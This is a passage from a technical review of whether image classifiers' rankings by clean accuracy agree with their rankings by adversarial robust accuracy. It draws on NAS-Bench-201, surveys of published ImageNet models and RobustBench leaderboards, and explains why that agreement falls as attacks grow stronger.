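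Dong and Yang defined this population by choosing which operations an edge may carry. The coefficient counts every resulting design equally, including cells with most of their connections removed, which nobody would use. Leaving out the weakest designs would probably lower the 0.985, and adding more of them would push it closer to 1. The figure describes this mixture of designs, which differs from the one an engineer faces when comparing five serious candidates.

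The networks are also all convolutional, and Wu and colleagues list the lack of vision Transformers, a newer family of image models, as a limitation. The pictures are small too, with 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR picture and only 768 in an ImageNet16-120 picture, while a typical ImageNet model takes in about 150,000. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear argument to explain why the damage from a change of fixed size grows with the number of inputs, so the perturbation size at which clean and robust rankings stop agreeing could be quite different for full-sized pictures.

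Finally, each design was trained with only two recipes. Neither data set varies the strength of the attack during training, the amount of data or the balance between clean and attacked pictures, all of which can move clean and robust accuracy in different directions. A correlation near 1 across designs under one recipe is compatible with a strongly negative correlation across recipes for one design. There is some sign of this in Bunzel's figures, where the adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy on average than the standardly trained ones. The best clean accuracies in the two data sets are about 95% after standard training and about 80% after adversarial training. Pooling the two would add millions of pairs in which the network with the higher clean accuracy was not trained against attacks.

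## Why agreement falls as attacks get stronger

A model's robust accuracy R is its clean accuracy C times its relative robustness S, the share of its correct answers that survive the attack:

$$R(\varepsilon) = C \times S(\varepsilon)$$

When ε is zero, S is 1 for every model, so the two rankings are the same. As ε grows, C stays fixed while S falls, faster for some models than for others. Models change places once the differences in S outweigh the differences in C. It is harder to explain why S differs so much between models, but it is partly because of how researchers measure it.

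### The crossing condition

Take two invented models with clean accuracies of 95% and 90%. Under a small attack, suppose their relative robustness is 0.72 and 0.74. They score 68.4% and 66.6%, so the first model keeps its lead. Under a larger attack, suppose the figures are 0.10 and 0.25. The scores are now 9.5% and 22.5%, and the order reverses. In general, a model B with lower clean accuracy overtakes a model A when

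$$\frac{S_B}{S_A} > \frac{C_A}{C_B}.$$

The right-hand side is 95/90, or about 1.056. The left-hand side is 1.028 under the small attack and 2.5 under the large one. A five-point lead in clean accuracy therefore offsets only a 5.6% advantage in relative robustness, and the lead among good models is often smaller.

The condition also limits how far agreement can fall. If A beats B on both clean accuracy and relative robustness, it must also beat B on robust accuracy. So τ between clean and robust accuracy is at least τ between clean accuracy and relative robustness. A stronger attack moves agreement towards this lower bound, which may be high or low.

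*Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) tested twelve ImageNet models on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. It defined relative robustness as accuracy on the corrupted photographs divided by clean accuracy. No attacker chooses these corruptions, but the arithmetic is the same. ResNet-101 has 77.4% clean accuracy and the small Transformer DeiT-Tiny has 74.5%, so DeiT-Tiny is more accurate on corrupted photographs only if its relative robustness is more than 1.039 times ResNet-101's. At the mildest severity, it is 1.034 times as high, and DeiT-Tiny trails by 63.3% to 63.6%. At the next level, it is 1.068 times as high, and DeiT-Tiny leads by 55.9% to 54.4%.

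Such crossings are rare among the twelve models. In their published results, the τ between clean and robust accuracy is 0.82 at the mildest severity and 0.76 at the harshest. Models with higher clean accuracy also tended to keep a larger share of it, so the floor at the harshest severity is 0.73.

The same calculation helps explain why agreement was so much higher in NAS-Bench-201 after adversarial training. In the five designs that Wu and colleagues tested at many attack sizes, relative robustness at 8/255 lies between 0.596 and 0.607, while clean accuracy ranges from 53% to 79%. Because relative robustness hardly varies, the order of robust accuracy depends on clean accuracy. At 32/255, the design with the lowest clean accuracy keeps 3.6% of its correct answers and the others keep about 1%, which is enough to reverse the order.

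After standard training, relative robustness varies far more, even under tiny attacks. Under APGD at 1/255, the designs that Jung and colleagues found by searching for clean accuracy keep about 20% of their correct answers, while the design that does best under that attack keeps at least 57%. This gap is nearly threefold, which is too large for any difference in clean accuracy between two good classifiers to offset.

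### Robustness curves

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing the accuracy at one chosen ε with a curve showing the share of images a model gets wrong at each ε. The curve starts at the clean error and never falls as ε grows. Two models swap ranks wherever their curves cross.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that such crossings can follow almost any pattern. For any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there exist a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every size on one list and the second at every size on the other. Both classifiers in the proof have perfect clean accuracy, so clean accuracy alone cannot show which is more robust at a given ε.

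Real networks also change rank as attacks get stronger. The group ran PGD on five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different training methods. The table shows robust accuracies in per cent, calculated from the group's published errors.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Robust loss, a provable defence | 57 | 43 | 27 |
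| Wide margins plus adversarial | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Wide margins for several distance measures | 46 | 26 | 9 |

The adversarially trained network is the most robust of the five at 1/255 and the second least robust at 8/255. The network with the provable defence is 0.92 times as accurate as the adversarially trained one at 1/255, 1.34 times as accurate at 4/255 and 3.4 times as accurate at 8/255.

Risse and colleagues do not report the clean accuracies, so τ with clean accuracy is unknown. But the rankings at 1/255 and 8/255 in their table disagree on four of the ten pairs, so the clean ranking's τ with at least one of them must be 0.6 or lower. Testing only one size would not reveal this disagreement. The group checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for a single size.

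Ambiguous pictures do not explain these reversals. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Risse and colleagues found that the closest two from different categories were 0.27 apart, or 69/255. An attacker would have to change each by about half that distance, 34/255, to make them identical. At 8/255, a classifier could still get every picture in the sample right.

### Margins and gradients

A picture's *margin* m(x), the quantity that Square Attack reduces, is the correct label's score minus the best rival score. Suppose that near the picture x the margin changes almost linearly with the pixel values. If the attacker adds a change δ, then

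$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}.$$

As in FGSM, the attacker does best to move every value by the full ε, here against the sign of its derivative. This takes ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, known as the gradient's L1 norm, off the margin. A correct prediction therefore survives if

$$m(x) > \varepsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_1} > \varepsilon.$$

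The ratio r is the picture's approximate distance from the decision boundary, where the label changes. Clean accuracy is the share of pictures with r above zero, and robust accuracy is the share with r above ε. A model can therefore have many pictures on the correct side of the boundary but most of them very close to it.

Suppose one network classifies a picture with a margin of 3 and a gradient norm of 300, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Its r is 0.01, or 2.6/255. Another network has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 100, so its r is 0.02, or 5.1/255. Both withstand an attack of 2/255, but only the second withstands 4/255, even though the first has the wider margin.

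Risse and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for linear classifiers with two classes. Göpfert warns that linear classifiers do not show every robustness effect, so the formula needs testing on neural networks.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested a similar approximation that uses the training loss instead of the margin. It predicts that an attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks of one design with different defences at different strengths, then attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. Across these networks, the average gradient norm predicted almost exactly how often the attack changed the label, regardless of the defence used.

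They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images at the original 32 pixels a side and enlarged to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the gradient norm grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and vulnerability grew with it. (Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to the number of inputs because they assumed weights of constant size, but networks normally start training with smaller weights when they have more inputs.) Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on image size.

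Two other findings in the paper suggest why the most accurate networks may be fragile. Continuing to train after the training loss stopped falling still raised test accuracy, but it increased the gradients and severely damaged robustness. The group also calculated that average pooling gives smaller gradients than the convolutions it would replace. Smaller gradients could explain why the NAS-Bench-201 design became more robust when average pooling replaced one of its convolutions, but nobody has checked this.

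### Jacobian and Hessian measures

The linear formula should become less reliable as ε grows, because the margin also curves. If the attacker moves every value by ε, with a pattern of signs s, the next term in the approximation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, s^{\top} H s,$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Going from 1/255 to 8/255 makes the linear term 8 times as large and this term 64 times as large. A measure based on gradients at the original picture should therefore predict robustness at small ε and gradually stop doing so. It should do better for FGSM, which uses only that gradient, than for attacks that recompute the gradient as they go.

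Both measures that Jung and colleagues tested follow this pattern. The first is the Jacobian norm, the square root of the sum of the squared rates at which each output score changes with each input value. The second is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, which gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. They computed both for all 6,466 designs, before and after training, on ten batches of 256 images.

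This supports the margin argument less than it appears to. The Jacobian norm is only the denominator of r, averaged over images, and it leaves out the margin. It might fail at large ε because margins matter more there, even if curvature plays no role. The choice of norm is less of a concern, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the L1 and L2 norms of the loss gradient were almost perfectly proportional across their networks.

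If the Jacobian measure does worse at large ε because it misses curvature, a measure based on the Hessian should do better there, but the two behaved much alike. One possible reason is that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue measures curvature in only one direction at the original image, while an attack may move in another direction and reach a point where the curvature is different. Curvature is therefore a plausible but so far untested explanation for the loss of correlation.

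*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) compared 15 quick measures, including these two, on the same designs. Most are *zero-cost proxies*, numbers computed from an untrained network to predict its accuracy after training. Correlations with robust accuracy were highest for FGSM, lower for PGD and lowest for APGD. The paper describes the correlations for each attack as steady across ε, which differs from what Jung and colleagues report for the Jacobian and Hessian. The drop from FGSM to APGD suggests that a more thorough search for damaging changes can weaken a predictor even if ε stays the same.

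Lukasik and colleagues then used a random forest, a standard prediction method, to estimate accuracy from all 15 measures together. They trained it on 80% of the designs and tested it on the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the forest explained, for attacks at 1/255.

| Image collection | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
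| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Clean accuracy is the easiest to predict on all three collections, but stronger attacks do not always make prediction harder. On ImageNet16-120, the forest predicted accuracy under APGD much better than it predicted accuracy under FGSM, the weaker attack.

The forest also shows that robust accuracy at this size is not mostly due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the most useful measure explained 84% of the variation in clean accuracy but almost none of the variation in accuracy under APGD. All 15 measures together explained 66% of the variation under APGD, on designs not used to train the forest. Relative robustness evidently depends on several properties of a design, and clean accuracy reflects only some of them.

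### Weak attacks and masked gradients

A weak attack can change the ranking of models if it overstates robust accuracy by a larger proportion for some models than for others. The error was very uneven in Jung and colleagues' results at 1/255. The designs with the highest clean accuracy kept 40% to 41% accuracy under PGD but only 18% to 19% under APGD, so PGD overstated their robustness by at least 21 points. The design that did best under APGD kept 54.0%. No design kept more than 58.9% under PGD, so PGD overstated the robustness of that design by at most 4.9 points.

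PGD overestimated robust accuracy much more for the designs with high clean accuracy than for the most robust design. This error may explain part of the agreement between the clean and PGD rankings, and a better attack removes it. When τ falls after a switch to a stronger attack, the lower value is usually more trustworthy.

Gradient attacks in particular can fail on networks with *masked gradients*, meaning gradients that are zero, tiny or uninformative even though damaging changes exist nearby. The formula for r is badly wrong for these networks, since a gradient close to zero implies a huge safe distance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not cover them. They cite 2018 work by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who broke the leading defences that masked gradients by substituting approximate gradients for the masked ones.

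Overconfidence can mask gradients without any deliberate defence, because it makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. It doesn't change the ratio r, because scaling up the scores multiplies the margin and its gradient by the same factor. Under weak attacks, this masking would raise τ if the networks with the highest clean accuracy are also the most confident, and lower it if the less accurate networks are the overconfident ones.

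A black-box attack that does more damage than a gradient attack is a sign of gradient masking. Among the designs with the highest clean accuracy in NAS-Bench-201, average accuracy at 1/255 was 68% to 70% under Square Attack, far higher than under APGD, so these averages don't show that sign. Jung and colleagues do not report this comparison for individual designs. It is unknown how much gradient masking affects τ in this collection.

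### Accuracies near zero

A strong enough attack leaves every standardly trained model with almost no correct answers, so the ranking depends on a few pictures. Suppose one model's robust accuracy is always 1.1 times another's. At 55% and 50%, the gap is 5 points, ten times the standard error of either measurement on 10,000 pictures. At 0.55% and 0.50%, the gap is five pictures, less than one standard error, so chance could easily reverse the order.

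Noise of this kind pulls τ towards zero, whether the underlying relation is positive or negative. Exact ties, which become common once many models reach zero robust accuracy, also pull τ-a towards zero. A τ near zero at large ε may therefore mean only that the models' robust accuracies differ too little to rank them reliably.

Ho and colleagues saw the effect with another predictor. For each of their twelve models, they measured how well an algorithm could cluster clean images using the network's internal features, and compared this with relative robustness under attack. At very small ε they expected little correlation, because no model had lost much accuracy. At intermediate sizes R² reached 0.44 under FGSM and 0.66 under DeepFool, a gradient attack that looks for a small change that flips the label. The correlation weakened again once all the models had very low accuracy. Twelve models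 is a small sample, but we would expect this rise and fall if a predictor works only when models differ enough in relative robustness.

The same problem complicates the Jacobian and Hessian results. If most designs have near-zero accuracy under APGD at 8/255, any predictor will look poor there, even one that estimates distance from the decision boundary well. In tests by Risse and colleagues, the standardly trained network's accuracy fell to 1% under PGD at only 4/255.

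### Networks that ignore the picture

A network that gives every image the same label is correct on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, which has ten classes of equal size. No attack can change its predictions, because they don't depend on the image, so its robust accuracy stays at 10% and its relative robustness is 1 at every ε. An ordinary network's robust accuracy can fall well below 10%, because the attacker alters each image to move the prediction away from the correct label.

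At small ε, such a network ranks last on both clean and robust accuracy, so its pairs with the other models are concordant. Once the other models' robust accuracy has dropped below 10%, it ranks first on robust accuracy, and those pairs become discordant. If 5% of the models in a large collection behaved like this, their pairs with the rest would make up about 9.5% of all pairs, and reversing only those pairs would lower τ by 0.19.

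This probably matters little in NAS-Bench-201. If all the edges into a cell's output are zero, the cell passes nothing on, and a network built from such cells gives the same output for every image. All such cells compute the same thing, so removing duplicates should leave at most one among the 6,466 designs, and it would be in only 0.03% of the pairs. Networks that almost always predict the same label could have a similar effect, but their number is unknown.

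Anyone could count them from the tables Jung and colleagues published, which show the labels each network gave to the pictures in each category under every attack and ε. The same files would allow a better test of the other measurement effects. One could take each network's lowest accuracy across the four attacks, keep only the networks that stay above 10% at the largest ε of interest, and compute τ for these networks at every smaller ε. If τ still fell steeply as ε grew, crowding near zero could not be the cause, and real differences in relative robustness would be the more likely explanation.

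## What surveys and leaderboards of published models show

The rank correlation between clean and robust accuracy across published models depends on which models a researcher includes. An early survey of 18 models concluded that the more accurate ones are less robust, but a survey of 326 models seven years later found a positive correlation.

### Eighteen ImageNet models in 2018

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet models that other researchers had released between 2012 and 2017. The models' clean accuracy ranged from 41.5% for MobileNet-0.25-128, a very small network, to 82.7% for NASNet, which a search program had designed.

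The group scored each model's robustness by the average size of the smallest change they found that made it output a randomly chosen wrong label, rather than by its robust accuracy at a fixed ε. They used a common set of 1,000 images, leaving out those that the model misclassified. For the ℓ∞ distance, their attack was an iterated version of FGSM.

The scores fell as clean accuracy rose. With accuracy as a fraction and pixel values between 0 and 1, the group fitted the line

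$$\text{distortion} = 0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 0.062.$$

On this line, an attacker needs a change of about 10/255 to fool AlexNet, a 2012 network with 56.9% clean accuracy, but only about 3/255 to fool NASNet. Halving a model's error rate lowers the required change by 0.02, or 5/255. Su and colleagues concluded that better accuracy generally reduces robustness. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) later cited the 18 models as evidence for a proposed law under which accuracy and robustness limit each other.

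The line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group fitted it to only six of the 18 models. These six were *non-dominated*, meaning that no other model was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Among non-dominated models, higher accuracy always comes with lower robustness, because a model that was more accurate than another and at least as robust would dominate it. Apart from exact ties, τ among non-dominated models is therefore −1 in any collection, even one where accuracy and robustness are positively correlated overall.

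The number of non-dominated models hints at a negative relation between accuracy and robustness. If the two were unrelated, the i-th most accurate of the 18 models would have a 1/i chance of being more robust than all the more accurate ones, and so being non-dominated. The expected number would then be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/18, or about 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The actual number is six, somewhat more than chance would produce.

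The other twelve models complicate the conclusion. MobileNet-0.50-160 has 59.1% clean accuracy, close to AlexNet's, but it was one of the most vulnerable networks while AlexNet was the most robust. Within the ResNet and Inception families, deeper versions were more accurate and also slightly more robust under the ℓ∞ measure. The negative trend thus came from differences between families, not within them.

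The robustness score also leaves out a model's clean errors, which makes it closer to relative robustness than to robust accuracy. An accurate model gets more of the hard pictures right, and those probably lie near its decision boundary, which could lower its score. To check for this bias, the group repeated the test on 327 pictures that all 18 models classify correctly, and the trend remained. The score is an average distance, so it doesn't give the ranking at any particular ε. NASNet's clean accuracy is 26 points higher than AlexNet's, so its robust accuracy must also be higher when ε is small enough.

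### A survey of 326 models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 published ImageNet models on nine properties, including clean accuracy, adversarial robustness, robustness to ordinary corruption, and size. They reported the Spearman correlation between every pair of properties, which was 0.44 for clean accuracy and adversarial robustness. By the rough conversion for normal data, that corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.30, meaning about 65% of model pairs fall in the same order on both measures.

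Their robustness score needs some care. They attacked each model with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD, both at 8/255, and computed

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sqrt{A_{\text{FGSM}} \times A_{\text{PGD}}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Relative robustness is the geometric mean of the two robust accuracies divided by clean accuracy. The 0.44 therefore means that more accurate models tended to keep a larger share of their correct answers, but it doesn't directly measure whether they got more images right under attack.

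Clean accuracy probably correlates more strongly with robust accuracy than with relative robustness, since its τ with relative robustness is a lower bound on its τ with robust accuracy. A positive τ with relative robustness is therefore stronger evidence that clean and robust rankings agree than the same τ with robust accuracy.

Differences between the models tested are a more likely reason than the division for why Hesse and colleagues found a positive relation and Su and colleagues a negative one, since both scores leave out the pictures a model gets wrong without an attack. Many newer designs do better on both measures. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2016, has 76% clean accuracy and a robustness score of 0.03, while ConvNeXtV2-B, from 2023, has 87% and 0.28. There are large exceptions, such as CLIP-L/14, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures and has the same 76% clean accuracy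 as ResNet-50 but a robustness score of 0.32.

The choice of models can also affect the correlation between robustness to attack and robustness to corruption. Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 across all 326 models, whereas an earlier study had reported a clear positive relation. When they kept the same attack, images and scores but selected models similar to those in the earlier study, the correlation rose to 0.65.

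### Training changes and the AutoAttack check

Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups of models that differ mainly in how they were trained. They scored each group twice, once with FGSM and PGD as above and once with AutoAttack. The table gives the group averages before and after each change in training.

| Change in training | Models per group | Clean accuracy | FGSM and PGD score | AutoAttack score |
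|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| Larger training set, Transformers | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Pre-training without labels, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Labelled and unlabelled pictures together | 13 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
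| A1, a 600-epoch standard recipe | 19 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |

The AutoAttack scores must also be relative to clean accuracy, because one adversarially trained model scores 0.74 and no ImageNet model on RobustBench comes near 74% robust accuracy. The AutoAttack perturbation was presumably also smaller than the one used for FGSM and PGD. AutoAttack is a stronger attack, so at the same perturbation size the adversarially trained models could not have got more answers right under it than under FGSM and PGD. RobustBench's usual size of 4/255 would fit.

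Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by eight points and greatly increases relative robustness, so an adversarially trained model and its standard counterpart almost always form a discordant pair.

Training on the larger ImageNet-21k collection instead of ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories raised clean accuracy for both convolutional networks and Transformers. Relative robustness barely changed for convolutional networks but fell from 0.21 to 0.17 for Transformers. Multiplying average clean accuracy by average relative robustness gives the Transformers a robust accuracy of about 17% before and 14% after, so they lost about as many points under attack as they gained on clean pictures. The fall in relative robustness is not firmly established, with a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2 for the first score and between 0.05 and 0.1 for AutoAttack.

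The last three rows cast the most doubt on the 0.44 correlation. Each change raises both clean accuracy and the FGSM and PGD score, which produces a positive correlation, but the robustness gains almost vanish under AutoAttack. The A1 recipe is the most extreme case. Its models have no adversarial training, yet under FGSM and PGD they appear nearly as robust as adversarially trained models, scoring 0.47 against 0.52. Under AutoAttack, they score 0.05 and the adversarially trained models score 0.68.

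Hesse and colleagues suggest that A1 training moves images further from the decision boundary. If that fully explained the gains, accuracy under AutoAttack should have improved by a similar amount. A1 training seems more likely to make the models harder for FGSM and ten-step PGD to attack, perhaps by masking gradients, without removing many of the image changes that fool them.

The group reports that every statistically significant conclusion in the correlation matrix stayed the same under AutoAttack, and that the two robustness scores have a rank correlation of 0.64 across the 326 models. The correlation between clean accuracy and robustness is therefore positive under AutoAttack as well as under the weaker attacks. But 0.64 is modest for two measures of the same property, and the average score fell from 0.20 to 0.04.

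They prefer their own protocol because AutoAttack reduces nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. This is a fair objection to the perturbation size, but keeping the strong attack and lowering ε would be better than using a weaker attack, which can rank models by how hard their weaknesses are to find.

### Three small perturbation sizes

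In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether models that process pictures more as people do are also harder to attack. They ran AutoAttack on 118 ImageNet models at perturbation sizes of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, which they chose so that robust accuracies would spread out instead of falling to zero.

The measure of human-likeness was BrainScore, a library of 106 benchmarks in three groups. *Neural* benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates. *Behavioural* benchmarks compare its answers with those of people in recognition experiments. *Engineering* benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as classifying pictures with reduced contrast or in an unfamiliar style. Of the three, the engineering benchmarks are the closest to clean accuracy, but they don't measure exactly the same thing.

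The group averaged each model's scores within the three groups and correlated the averages with robust accuracy:

| Average score | Sizes with a significant correlation | Most variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 | 13% |
| Behavioural | 0.25/255 | 7.1% |
| Engineering | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 | 27% |

Engineering performance was the best predictor of robust accuracy at the smaller perturbation sizes but had no significant relation with it at 1/255. With 118 models, a linear correlation is significant at the 5% level if it explains a little over 3% of the variance. So the share that engineering performance explains fell from as much as 27% to about 3% or less, while the attacker's limit grew by less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Jung and colleagues' networks show the same loss of agreement, but the models here are much more varied and the attack is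 stronger.

Hoak and colleagues also correlated robust accuracy with each of the 106 benchmarks separately. As ε grew, the correlations with neural benchmarks mostly stayed stable or became more positive. Those with behavioural benchmarks mostly fell, and many were negative at the two larger values of ε. The engineering benchmarks ended up with some of the highest correlations and some of the lowest.

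Several of the benchmarks with the strongest positive correlations involve texture and shape. Some measure whether a model labels a picture by its outline when outline and surface texture conflict, as in a cat with an elephant's skin. A result from Hesse and colleagues may explain this link. In their matched comparison, adversarial training raised the share of decisions based on shape from 0.29 to 0.72. If the 118 models include even a few adversarially trained ones, they could produce a correlation between shape and robustness that is weak evidence about the rest.

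Testing 106 benchmarks at three sizes also gives 318 coefficients, of which about 16 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The strongest are worth retesting on new models. The sample also depended on which models were available. BrainScore lists 434 models, of which 197 were public. The group dropped 72 that would not load or did not fit ImageNet, and another seven that AutoAttack could not run on.

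### Adversarially trained models on RobustBench

The surveys above consist mostly of models without adversarial training. Bunzel divides RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models into four tracks, each with its own dataset and threat model. The table compares the ten most robust models in each track with the rest, whose averages are calculated from the published ones.

| Track | Models | Clean accuracy, ten most robust | Clean accuracy, the others | Best standard model |
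|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.65% | 86.79% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 93.80% | 89.78% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 74.87% | 63.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 77.94% | 70.71% | 91.00% |

In every track, the ten most robust models have higher clean accuracy than the rest, by 4 to 11 points. Among adversarially trained models, then, clean and robust accuracy tend to rise together. (A caption in Bunzel's paper puts all the CIFAR-10 models below 64% clean accuracy, but its tables give an average of 87.49% for the track.)

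The ten most robust models trail the best standard model by 5.7 to 21.2 points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training explains only part of this gap, because the best standard models often use different designs. On ImageNet, Bunzel found a standard baseline with the same or nearly the same design for each of the 30 models. The robust models trail these baselines by an average of 8.5 points, compared with 17.9 against the best standard model. The robust model is more accurate than its matched baseline in only two comparisons in the whole collection, by 0.40 and 0.39 points.

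A reader could draw opposite conclusions from one leaderboard, depending on whether standard models are included. Within a track, higher clean accuracy goes with higher robustness. Standard models have the highest clean accuracy but almost no robustness at these perturbation sizes, so including them adds many discordant pairs, in which the model with higher clean accuracy is less robust.

A difference between averages is not a rank correlation, and a few extreme models can strongly influence it. Bunzel's largest gap implies that one CIFAR-10 model has only 44.7% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy can be no higher, which puts it below the track's average of 53.4%. This model will form concordant pairs with most of the others, however clean and robust accuracy are related among models that anyone would deploy.

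### A stronger attack on the leaders

The order at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard depends on the attack, even though every model was tested with AutoAttack. RobustBench also accepts results from better attacks, and its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards list the lowest known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. The table shows the top two models on each.

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
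|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10: the same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100: WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100: the same with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it appears to raise robust accuracy by about two points and lower clean accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so both pairs of original and modified networks are discordant. Researchers then ran APGD with approximate gradients in place of the ones that the operation disrupts. The modified networks' robust accuracy fell below that of the originals, and both pairs became concordant.

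A small trade-off between clean and robust accuracy came from the measurement. The clean accuracies in each pair differ by only eight or nine images out of 10,000, so a new test set might change the order again. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column, where a MeanSparse model is the most robust in all four tracks.

### Six ImageNet models by hand

Six adversarially trained ImageNet models illustrate the value of τ among models near the top of the field. Bunzel reports both clean and robust accuracy for the first. For the other five, from research groups led by Chang Liu and Naman Deep Singh, the robust accuracies below are clean accuracy multiplied by the AutoAttack score in Hesse and colleagues' results.

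| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Liu's Swin-B | 77% | 57.0% |
| Liu's ConvNeXt-B | 77% | 56.2% |
| Singh's ViT-B | 77% | 54.7% |
| Singh's ConvNeXt-B | 76% | 54.7% |
| Singh's ViT-S | 73% | 48.2% |

Six models make 15 pairs. Swin-L leads all five others on both accuracies, which gives five concordant pairs. ViT-S trails the four remaining models on both, which gives four more. Singh's ConvNeXt-B trails both of Liu's models on both accuracies, for a total of 11. Three pairs tie on clean accuracy, and one ties on robust accuracy as far as the rounded figures can show. No pair is clearly discordant, so

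$$\tau_a = \frac{11-0}{15} \approx 0.73, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{11}{\sqrt{14 \times 12}} \approx 0.85.$$

If unrounded figures broke the tie on robust accuracy and made that pair of models discordant, τ-a would be 0.67. A stronger attack might lower the MeanSparse model's robust accuracy by a few points, as it did on the CIFAR datasets, but the model leads by five points and would probably stay ahead.

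Nine of the 11 concordant pairs involve either Swin-L or ViT-S, the largest and smallest of the six networks. ViT-S has 22 million weights, and the four in the middle have 87 or 88 million each. Among those four, two of the six pairs are concordant and four are tied, so τ-a falls to 0.33. An engineer who has already decided on this network size therefore can't rely much on clean accuracy to choose among the four.

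With only six models, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.36 if the two rankings were unrelated, so 0.73 is roughly two standard deviations from zero. The models are also hardly independent, because two groups trained five of them.

### How models get into the sample

Size explains the six-model result better than it explains the survey of 326. Hesse and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.31 between the number of weights and clean accuracy, and of 0.18 between the number of weights and adversarial robustness. The standard formula for a partial correlation, which estimates what remains once a third quantity is held constant, gives

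$$\frac{0.44 - 0.31 \times 0.18}{\sqrt{(1-0.31^2)(1-0.18^2)}} \approx 0.41.$$

Model size explains very little of the 0.44 correlation in that survey, although larger models are somewhat better on both clean and robust accuracy. Size may matter more on the leaderboards, since the top CIFAR models are all very deep or very wide versions of one design.

The effect of training data is harder to separate out. Bunzel counts 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models as using extra data, but only one of the 30 ImageNet models. The CIFAR figures understate the differences in training data. RobustBench lists its CIFAR-10 leader as using no extra data, although its developers trained it on an additional 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. The CIFAR-100 leader used 50 million. If synthetic images improve both clean and robust accuracy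 under adversarial training, as their use in both leading models suggests, then τ across the leaderboard partly reflects which developers had the resources to generate and train on them.

Publication dates have a similar effect. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 87.0% to 91.4%, with a peak of 93.2% in 2023. Robust accuracy also rose over this period as researchers competed for the top of the leaderboard. An old model and a new one will therefore often form a concordant pair because methods improved, which doesn't help someone choosing among this year's models.

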